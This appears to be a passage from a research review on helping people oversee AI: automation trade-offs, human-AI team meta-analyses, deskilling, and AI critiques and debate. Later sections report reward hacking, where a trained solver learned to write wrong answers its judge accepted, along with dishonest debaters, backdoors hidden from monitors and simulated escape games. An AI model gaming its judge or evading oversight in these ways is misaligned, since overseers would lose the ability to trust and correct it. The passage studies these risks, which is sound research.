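Experiments on older kinds of automation support this. The more a system does, the more it helps while it works, and the worse people cope when it stops. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments on tasks such as monitoring an industrial process found this pattern. It ranked the versions of the automation in each experiment from least to most automated and correlated the ranking with people's performance. A correlation of 1 would mean performance always rose with more automation, and −1 would mean it always fell. The average correlation was 0.51 while the automation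 worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to take over.

The effect looked much stronger in six experiments that compared help with analysis against help with choosing an action, with correlations of 0.68 and −0.90. This suggests that designers should be most careful when a tool goes from helping people analyse to helping them choose. But only two of the six experiments seem to have measured how people coped with a breakdown, so the −0.90 rests on little evidence. Breakdowns are also usually easier to notice than bad advice, because a wrong recommendation can look just like a right one.

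Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for the trade-off in expert operators doing realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator, and report that it did not appear. Defenders of the trade-off reply that the simulation's design and measures limit what can be concluded from this result. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 earlier experiments, so it is still unclear how far the trade-off applies to experienced overseers.

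### When a formula beats an expert

Withholding a recommendation also has a downside if the tool would have been right and the overseer is wrong. Psychologists have known since Paul Meehl's work in the 1950s that even very simple tools can be right when an expert is wrong. They compare two ways of using a set of facts to predict something, such as whether a patient will relapse. In the clinical method, an expert weighs the facts informally and perhaps discusses them with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation combines them.

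*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl) reports that formulas almost always did as well as or better than experts across 136 studies of many kinds of prediction. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues) reports that formulas had an average advantage of about 10% in predicting human health and behaviour, and were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Formulas had no large advantage in the remaining studies, but a formula that only matches an expert still saves the expert's time.

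A tool can therefore sometimes do work that people need judgement for. A professional uses judgement to weigh up a patient's history, but an equation can often do it at least as well. Like Sumner's rule about long comments, the equation turns a decision that depended on experience into a procedure.

Building the formula still takes some judgement. Another psychologist, Robyn Dawes, argued that even formulas that give every factor the same weight can do well, as long as somebody has picked the right factors and knows whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. On this view, experts are good at knowing which factors matter but less good at combining them consistently.

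Many oversight jobs do not meet the conditions for using a formula. The cases have to be similar enough that the same facts matter each time, somebody has to be able to record those facts, and the outcome has to become known so that the formula can be checked against it. The Los Angeles court's requests for default judgment come fairly close, because there are thousands of them and the same legal requirements apply to each. The decision to accept 4% of Bun's code in unsafe blocks does not, because it was a single case and no later event will settle whether the trade-off was right. Fuzzy tasks, where experts may disagree about the answer, rarely have an outcome to check against.

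A formula also can't account for facts that aren't among its inputs. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema this evening, but anybody who learns that the person has just broken a leg should discard the prediction. Overseers who can overrule a formula will catch cases like this, but they may also overrule it on a hunch and lose its advantage.

A researcher can test one of these formulas on past outcomes of the kind it will predict, but a general-purpose AI assistant may start a job with no track record on it. An overseer has good reason to defer to the assistant's recommendations only after somebody has measured how often they are right. Even then, research that compares experts with formulas doesn't show how well the two do together.

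### People and AI deciding together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured humans alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as an overseer would. On average, humans and AI together did better than humans alone (augmentation) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (no synergy).

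Results differed between two tasks in this collection, even though the same researchers ran both with the same interface, participant pool and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people gained 14 points by working with the AI, which closed 78% of the gap between them and the AI. But the AI alone still did four points better than the combination. On the birds, people alone did better than the AI alone, and the combination did better than either.

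Vaccaro and colleagues used a measure called Hedges' g to average results from tasks with different scoring. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely the scores spread, with a small correction for experiments with few participants. A g of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points if the standard deviation is 10 points, but only 2 points if the standard deviation is 4.

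In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis*. It found the same pattern in experiments on generative AI, almost none of which were in their earlier analysis.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Together, compared with humans alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Number of comparisons | 370 | 1,955 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
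| Number of comparisons | 370 | 171 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means that the average person working with AI does better than about 70% of people working alone. A g of −0.35 means that the average human-AI combination does better than only about 36% of the results from the stronger of the two working alone. Both can be true because a person who takes advice from a much better AI can improve a great deal and still do worse than the AI alone.

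The loss was larger in the update, but the margins of error overlap (−0.52 to −0.18, against −0.39 to −0.07 in 2024), so the difference doesn't show that people have become worse at working with AI. The update's two averages also can't be added together to get the AI's lead over people, because most of the experiments behind the 0.53 didn't measure the AI alone.

The 2024 figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap was closed, because every experiment measured humans alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Where the AI outperformed the humans, the combination scored 0.74 standard deviations above humans alone and 0.54 below the AI alone. The full gap was therefore about 1.28, and working with the AI closed about 58% of it. This estimate is only a guide, because the two averages come from separate calculations and use different standard deviations.

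When humans were better than the AI at a task, by contrast, the combination beat both by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. This is discouraging for oversight, because overseers are often given tools for tasks where the AI is better than they are. The type of task also mattered. Combining humans with AI led to a loss of 0.27 on tasks that involved choosing from a fixed set of options, as an overseer does when approving or rejecting something, and a gain of 0.19 on tasks that involved creating content, though that gain could be chance.

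### What dividing the labour changes

In most of these experiments, the person and the AI both answered the whole question, and the person then had to reconcile the answers. They could instead each do a different part of the work. For example, a tool could check whether a debt is too old to sue over while the overseer considers whether the documents prove who owns it. The overseer would then have no AI verdict to follow or resist on their part of the work.

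Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis fixed such a division in advance. They showed an average gain of 0.22 over the better party, but the estimate was far too uncertain to rule out chance. In the update, experiments with some division of labour showed larger gains over humans alone and better results relative to the better party, though the latter could still mean a smaller loss rather than a gain. The comparison doesn't establish that dividing the work caused the improvement, because these experiments may also differ in their tasks and participants. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that explanation as a hypothesis to test.

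A bad division can also do harm, as GPT-5-mini's ten gardening questions did. A fixed division made by someone who knows the job may avoid this, at least for cases like the ones they had in mind.

### How far to trust the averages

The comparison most relevant to choosing between a human, an AI and a team has the least evidence. Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the update measured the AI alone, and they supplied 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes. Researchers who measure the AI alone may study different tasks from researchers who don't. After removing eight experiments with unusual results, Vaccaro and colleagues found a loss of 0.20 instead of 0.35, and the effect was still clearly below zero.

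The standard for synergy is also slightly too strict. If a person and an AI are equally good, one of them will still score higher by luck in any experiment, and the combination has to match that lucky score. This makes the average loss look a little larger than it is, particularly in small experiments.

The gain over humans alone may be overstated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. This pattern can arise when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, although a second test found no sign of missing studies. The gains also include improvements in speed and creative quality, not only accuracy. The update accepts only peer-reviewed papers, so it lags behind the newest models.

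AI agents did nearly all the work of the update, from finding papers to extracting figures. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step. An AI from another company agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83% of those about full papers, and it found no wrong figures in the 30 papers whose data it checked. These results are reassuring, but the samples were small. Even if the update is accurate, results vary so much between experiments that neither average can predict the result of a particular oversight job.

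### When a team can beat its better member

Arithmetic explains some of the variation. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) analyses any rule that combines a person's answer with an AI's using how confident each is. Such a rule can beat the better of the two only if their mistakes differ enough and their confidence helps to show which of them is right.

Take yes-or-no questions on which the person and the AI are each right 80% of the time. What they can achieve together depends on the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they make mistakes independently and 1 if they always make the same ones. The chance that both are wrong is

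both wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

where e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation. The last column in the table assumes that confidence identifies the right answer in 70% of disagreements.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | They disagree | Perfect router's accuracy | Accuracy using confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 96% | 86.4% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 16% | 88% | 83.2% |
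| 0.9 | 18.4% | 3.2% | 81.6% | 80.6% |

As the two parties' errors become more alike, they have fewer disagreements to gain from. According to Guo and colleagues, the remaining disagreements also become less useful, because they tend to be cases where both parties are unsure. Once the errors are correlated beyond some level, no rule of this kind can beat the better of the two.

The requirement is harder to meet when the AI is much more accurate than the person. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and the person 80%, with independent errors. Only the AI is right on 19% of questions and only the person on 4%, so someone who always sides with the AI is right in 83% of disagreements. An overseer who settles 80% of disagreements correctly would therefore lower accuracy from the AI's 95% to 94.4%. This may explain much of the loss that Vaccaro and colleagues found when the AI was the stronger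 party, even if people have no special tendency to defer too much to AI.

Guo and colleagues also give a formula for the level of correlation at which gains become impossible, but it holds only when both parties are only slightly more accurate than chance. If both are right 80% of the time, the formula gives a correlation above 1, which cannot occur. Their general result is more useful than their worked examples, which apply a simplified version of the formula at 75% and 80% accuracy.

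The limit applies to combining existing answers, not to a discussion that leads to a new answer or a tool that finds evidence which changes the person's mind. It matters for recommendations because people who adopt an AI's mistakes make errors more like the AI's. This helps explain why routing corrected fewer of Sonnet's mistakes after Shi and colleagues' raters had seen Sonnet's shortlist.

### Asking for the overseer's answer first

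People are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, so one remedy is to make them commit to a decision first. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used this order to test an AI that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 videos and scored each from one to five on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with them, and could revise their own scores.

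The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The analysis uses 26 of these planted errors, all of which a viewer could detect from the video. The instructions warned that the AI could be wrong but did not mention that any scores had been changed.

The experts clearly disagreed with the AI on 44% of the planted errors, compared with 10% of its correct scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Yet they revised only 21% of their own scores on the items with planted errors, which Dong and colleagues describe as a difference between detecting a problem and acting on it.

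But an expert who has already given a sensible score has no reason to change it on seeing a bad one. A revision towards the planted score and away from the right one would show over-reliance. About 17% of the revisions on these items were of this kind, amounting to roughly 11 of 312 ratings. The experts failed to object to more than half the planted errors but adopted very few of them. Giving their own scores first may have protected them, but the experiment can't show how much because no group saw the AI's scores from the start.

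The same attachment to first answers can keep people from using good advice. The narrator of a video about cell division put DNA copying in the wrong phase. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI flagged the mistake. When the AI's score was right or nearly right, the experts revised their own scores only 17% of the time, though many of the experts' scores may not have needed revision.

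On the items without planted errors, the experts' average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's work. Nobody rescored the videos without the AI, so some of this improvement may come from scoring them a second time. The reference score also came from one researcher who had read the AI's comments. The improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points when measured against the experts' own consensus from before they saw the AI's work.

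### Arguments for and against each option

Another remedy keeps the AI's analysis but leaves out the recommendation. EU law requires online platforms to let users report illegal content with reasons, and *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of helping people do this. The study analysed the results of 450 participants in Germany. Each participant read a feed of 12 invented posts, two of them illegal under German criminal law, and had to pick the provision that each illegal post broke.

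A third of the participants worked without AI. Another third saw one suggested provision with a short reason, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. For everyone with AI help, the AI was right about one of the two illegal posts and wrong about the other.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
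| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

The arguments made a large difference when the AI was wrong. When it was right, the difference could be due to chance. Participants who saw the arguments took longer. When the AI was right, their median time was 236 seconds, compared with 204 for those who saw one suggestion.

When the AI was wrong, the display with arguments still favoured its mistake, because the wrong provision came with stronger supporting arguments than the alternatives, some of which had only placeholder text. People were nevertheless much better at resisting the mistake than when the AI explicitly suggested it. The benefit was greatest when the wrong provision was close to the right one, such as incitement when the right answer was hate speech. It shrank sharply when the wrong provision was legally irrelevant, probably because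 people could see the irrelevance for themselves.

Half of the AI's answers were wrong in this experiment, which is far more than most organisations would tolerate. The next table uses the same accuracies to estimate results at other error rates.

| AI's error rate | One suggestion | For and against | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84.7% | 81.6% | 95% |
| 14% | 81.0% | 80.9% | 86% |
| 30% | 74.5% | 79.6% | 70% |
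| 50% | 66.4% | 78.0% | 50% |

On these figures, a recommendation gives better overall accuracy when the AI is wrong less than about one time in seven. But at the lower error rates, the AI alone is more accurate than people with either kind of help. The calculation assumes that people treat the AI the same way at every error rate. They probably trust it more as it improves, and would then catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

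Overall accuracy may be the wrong standard if some mistakes do more harm than others. If the AI makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, people who see a single suggestion would correct 23 of them, and people who see arguments would correct 37. But the second group would reject about 45 more of the AI's correct answers. The arguments are worth having if accepting an AI mistake does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a correct answer. That seems likely when overseers are looking for sabotage or a dangerous medical error, but not when they are sorting routine complaints.

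Although classification improved, trained assessors saw no reliable difference in the quality of the reasons people wrote, whether they had arguments, a suggestion or no AI. When the AI pointed to an overly broad provision, 92% of people with arguments chose severe action such as removing the post, compared with 82% of those with one suggestion. That difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the arguments helped people choose a proportionate response. The participants were ordinary users, and lawyers might need the arguments less.

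Longer explanations are a weaker remedy than either of these. The 2024 analysis found that explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over humans working alone, but that average doesn't show whether they helped people when the AI was wrong.

### Doctors and the loss of skill

Some of the largest apparent gaps between experts and AI are in medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 304 difficult published cases in which an AI system diagnosed 80% to 85.5% correctly and 21 physicians averaged 20%. But the physicians were generalists, and the researchers had barred them from using search engines or consulting colleagues. Part of the gap may therefore come from missing facts, which a search tool could supply without recommending a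 diagnosis. The researchers also had links to Microsoft, which had an interest in the result.

A gap between human and AI performance on selected cases doesn't guarantee that AI assistance will help in ordinary practice. During a colonoscopy, AI can highlight possible adenomas, growths that sometimes turn into cancer, while the doctor decides what to do about them. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2023 randomised trial, run under everyday conditions, in which this assistance did not increase detection.

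Another colonoscopy study suggests that doctors may come to depend on such help. It compared procedures that experienced doctors carried out without AI, before and after their clinics began using it routinely. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If this was a loss of skill, then in about one patient in 17 the doctors were missing adenomas they would once have found.

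Critics doubt this result for several reasons. The before and after groups of patients differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas. The study covered only 19 doctors and didn't report how long they spent examining the bowel. Neither the number of adenomas per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, although one would expect both to fall if the doctors had become much worse at looking. The study wasn't randomised, so it cannot separate these explanations.

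Aviation is a more established example. Margondai and colleagues explain that pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual flying skills but become worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what has failed and deciding what to do next. Overseers of AI need much the same abilities. By contrast, reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies found that calculators improved students' problem-solving. But a calculator's user still decides what to calculate, whereas a tool that recommends a verdict can take over the decision itself. It is still unclear whether this makes AI worse for skills than earlier tools.

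Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator will be to step in. She called this an irony of automation, and the paper extends it to AI agents. One of their examples is experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. If companies then train new models on the approvals of tired or deskilled overseers, the damage could spread to those models. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue from existing research and report no new measurements.

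Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses that make people think, and organisations to rotate overseers and preserve their skills. Organisations could preserve skills by having overseers decide a small, random share of cases without the tool. This would reduce accuracy somewhat on those cases, but it would give overseers practice and show whether their unaided performance was changing.

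Without such a check, a loss of skill can make a tool look better than it is. Suppose the reference is 90%, and overseers score 75% alone and 85% with the tool. The tool then closes two-thirds of the gap. If their unaided accuracy later falls to 70% while their aided accuracy stays at 85%, the tool will appear to close three-quarters of the gap, even though overseers' decisions have not improved.

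## Helping overseers weigh arguments with critiques and debate

An AI can also help an overseer decide what the evidence shows by answering questions about a case, criticising a proposed answer, or debating another AI with the overseer as judge.

### Three ways for an AI to argue

In consultation, the judge questions a single model. A judge who can't solve a problem may still notice that the model has given two incompatible answers, or that its explanation of a step makes no sense. But the judge has to think of the questions, and a model that is consistently wrong will pass this kind of test.

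A critique points to a particular fault. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The program checked whether a file's address began with those characters, and an AI critic objected that a folder with a similar name would get past the check, as "/safedir-old" would. Finding this fault takes some experience of security, but confirming it takes only a minute. The judge still has to decide whether each reported fault is real and serious, and whether the critic has missed anything.

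In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers before a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), in the hope that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. A debater defending a false answer must keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw and has an incentive to look for it. The judge must still recognise the flaw once the opponent points it out, even when both sides sound confident. A dishonest debater may also build an argument so tangled that the judge can't follow it, which researchers call the obfuscated-arguments problem.

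### Early results

Bowman and colleagues tested consultation in 2022 with a chat model that was weak by today's standards.

| | Exam questions | Stories with a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People questioning the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Questioning the model closed 55% of the gap to the experts on the exam questions and 63% on the stories, and on both tasks people using the model did better than the model alone. But each figure for people comes from only four participants, after the researchers dropped a fifth participant from each task for doing better unaided than the model did. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which no overseer of a real system would.

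The participants described sensible ways of testing the model. On the exam questions, they asked it for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, or asked about each option separately after clearing the conversation. For the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the text, so some of the gain on that task came from search.

*Confirmation bias* reanalyses these conversations and suggests a simpler explanation for the exam results. People were less likely to be right when they went beyond a single exchange with the model. Many may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, which would raise accuracy even if nobody weighed any arguments. But harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove this explanation. If it is right, the advantage will disappear once models know everything their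 overseers know.

At OpenAI, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. They then trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to critique code, using ratings of how well critiques described the bugs. CriticGPT caught far more inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues attributed the reviewers' shortfall mainly to writing shorter reviews, then to not knowing particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

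CriticGPT also reported more bugs that didn't exist. When reviewers started from its comments and edited them, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones. The reviewers often deleted comments but seldom added any, so they helped mainly by filtering.

In another test, people reviewed answers that an earlier rater had called flawless but in which CriticGPT had found a problem. When shown the critique, they substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. Second raters without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat overstates the critiques' effect, because the answers CriticGPT flagged were probably worse than average.

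Debate took longer to show benefits. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early experiments. In 2022, debates of one or two turns between people did not help human judges answer questions about stories. A year later, longer debates helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did. Khan and colleagues then used AI debaters and got the large improvement described earlier.

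In the successful experiments, the debaters could read the story but the judge could not, so a debater could win by quoting the decisive passage. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also see the passage, which suggests that part of the advantage came from finding evidence. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested AI judges on tasks where the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

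### People who know the AI is usually right

Overseers usually know, or can guess, the AI's answer. *Confirmation bias* tests whether help still works when people know this answer and know it is right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

In its first study, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, a version of GPT-3.5, was right on exactly three of the four. People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, significantly worse than the model's 75%.

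Consulting the model therefore closed about 80% of the gap to it, while copying its answers would have closed the whole gap. Each person had one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of the 192 people (37.5%) answered theirs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. When the model was right, people were right about 82% of the time.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-turn debate. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for people who only questioned the model, but the arguments had no statistically significant overall benefit. They did better when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Offering people a bonus made no difference.

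The second study gave people more time and let them use the web. It paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer to each question, which was again right 75% of the time. Half also got a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested points likely to send a non-expert in a useful direction, so a better list might have helped.

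On average, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their own research, even when it was wrong. This was apparently confirmation bias: they noticed evidence that supported the answer and gave too little weight to the rest. A group of only ten people did the same research without seeing any AI output and scored 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. Scores varied at least twice as much in this group as in the others, which would make sense if people in the other groups had mostly followed the same answers.

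### Debates about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with strong views on COVID-19, half of them mainstream and half sceptical. The participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. In the debates, one copy of GPT-4o argued for a claim and another against it over three rounds, and the judge could question either. In the comparison condition, a single copy argued for the side the researchers assigned it, which was correct about half the time. The AI systems had reference sources to cite in both conditions.

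Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, closing about a fifth of the gap to perfect accuracy. Across 448 sessions with a single adviser, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

Debate had the largest advantage over a single adviser among judges with mainstream views, who ended up 15.2 points more accurate after debates. They were talked out of a correct answer in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates. Sceptical judges' accuracy rose from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate, but it also rose with a single adviser, and the 4.7-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance.

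### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose scientific and technological topics that few people know much about. They selected participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed, for example, is likely to misjudge a statement about how the United States regulated them. The 507 participants were split across five conditions, and each judged one dispute. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words.

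Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant improvement. With a single adviser, which also argued for an assigned side, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. These percentages are consistent with groups of about 92 and 80 people, which would mean that 15 more people were right after the debate and two fewer after talking to the adviser.

The contrast between the two groups looks clearer than it is because they had different starting points. The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so even guessing again would have raised its accuracy. With about 92 people, its final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The debate group's lead of about nine points over the single-adviser group could also be chance. The experiment is good evidence that debate changed some wrong answers to right ones, but weaker evidence that it made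 people reliable judges.

Pooling several people's answers after debates, weighted by confidence, had a larger effect, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. In a larger sample, people were right 61.3% of the time overall but 74.0% of the time when their confidence after a debate was at least 75 out of 100. An organisation could use these confidence ratings to decide which cases need a second judge.

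AI judges benefited less from the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models already had most of the facts, so they had little to gain, while the small one may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments. Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges. When prompted to answer as a person with a particular background and beliefs, these judges reached 78.5% after debates, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

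### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how often the single adviser was right.

| Experiment | Adviser right | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with arguments for both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Confirmation bias*, first study | 75% | 55% to 69% | 55% to 73% |
| Rahman and colleagues | about 50% | 61.4% to 60.0% | 63.2% to 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 50% | 51.3% to 48.8% | 41.3% to 57.6% |

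(The 55% is the starting accuracy of both groups in the first study together.)

The COVID-19 experiment compared debate with an adviser that argued for the wrong side half the time, which is an easy baseline to beat. The reported results imply that judges were 84% accurate when their adviser was right and 37% accurate when it was wrong. If people responded the same way to an adviser that was right 75% of the time, they would be about 72% accurate, slightly above the 70.1% they reached with debate. The two approaches would be equally accurate if the adviser were right about 70% of the time.

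Debate may therefore be worth little for everyday questions that an AI usually gets right. It helps when the AI is wrong, which may not be rare if the AI is trying to mislead the overseer. Experimenters imitate this danger by assigning the AI the wrong side half the time. *Confirmation bias* instead imitates an honest but fallible system. The paper states that no known published test had shown human judges using an oversight method beating people who had only heard a modern model argue for the answer it preferred.

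The results also depend on what each party knew. Khan and colleagues' judges could not read the story, so almost any accurate quotation gave them new information. People in the second *Confirmation bias* study could search the web, and without AI they did nearly as well as GPT-4, so its answer added little and gave them a reason to stop searching.

As *Confirmation bias* describes, Khan and colleagues found that people agreed more with stronger single advisers, so people were less accurate when the adviser had to defend an assigned answer. In debates, by contrast, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, presumably because each debater also used that skill to expose flaws in the other's case.

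Questioning a single model may also become less useful as models improve. In 20 of the 72 cases where people in the first *Confirmation bias* study corrected GPT-3.5, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from what it told them. A stronger model will make fewer such slips, and a deceptive one may make none.

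### What happens as the difference in strength grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of successful oversight depends on how much stronger the AI is than its overseer. They had AI models of different strengths play four games in which one side oversees the other, and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

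D is the other side's rating in the game minus the overseer's. The overseer wins half the time when D is 0, 24% of the time when D is 200, and 9% when D is 400.

A system's rating in a game can differ from its general ability. In Engels and colleagues' model, the game rating is flat until a system is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off when extra ability no longer helps. The slopes of the two sides' lines determine how much a general advantage matters. If the two sides would be evenly matched at equal ability, and each point of general ability adds half a point in the game, an AI system's general lead of 400 points becomes a game lead of 200. The overseer then wins 24% of the time instead of 9%.

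The trends in debate were encouraging, since stronger AI judges did better and stronger debaters were no harder to judge. When the overseer had to find backdoors in code, the attacker's rating rose faster with model capability than the overseer's did. Stronger attackers were better at writing backdoors that worked, but those backdoors were no harder to spot.

The researchers then estimated how often oversight would succeed when the system is 400 points stronger in general ability. They allowed for chains of oversight, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step must succeed, so a chain of three steps that each succeed 90% of the time works only 73% of the time. With the best number of steps, the estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for a game about finding a hidden enemy, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for a simulated escape.

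Most of debate's lead comes from the fact that a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time. At this difference in strength, the judge would do barely better than chance. *Confirmation bias* also points out that the questions did not get harder, so the upward slope for judges may only mean that stronger judges knew more of the answers. All the players were AI models, so the ratings are weak evidence of where a human judge would fall.

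Debate can still help when the judge is weaker than the debaters. Elasky and colleagues had a weaker AI judge decide whether a stronger model's solution to a coding or logic problem was correct. Such verdicts could serve as labels for training AI systems. The judge could see the problem and the solution. In one condition, the stronger model also defended its solution. In the debate condition, another copy of the stronger model acted as a critic, free to agree or disagree. The table shows how often each model solves the problems by itself and how much the critic raised the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

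| Stronger model and judge | Solved alone | Change in judge's score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 (could be chance) |

The Gemini pair had the widest gap in ability and still gained 14 points. The larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair had almost the same gap, but only the Qwen judge improved, and its gain halved to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that separate the successes from the failures. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Among the correct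 verdicts that were reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The two conditions fit the results, but with only five pairs they are still a hypothesis.

The critic's first message produced all of the improvement, and further rounds of argument changed almost nothing. For a single verdict, one independent critique may therefore work as well as a full debate and take less effort.

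### When the AI trains to win

The debaters in these experiments had no training in beating the particular judge. An AI system that learns from a judge's verdicts will find the judge's weaknesses, which is called reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic can prevent this. They trained one Gemini model, the solver, on maths problems, using the verdicts of a weaker Gemini model as the reward. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its answers got worse, because it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

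The judge stayed reliable for much longer when the solver faced a critic. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, so debate closed 45% of the gap to a model trained on the correct answers, which reached 77.3%. The stability may matter more than the two extra points, because on a task without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training.

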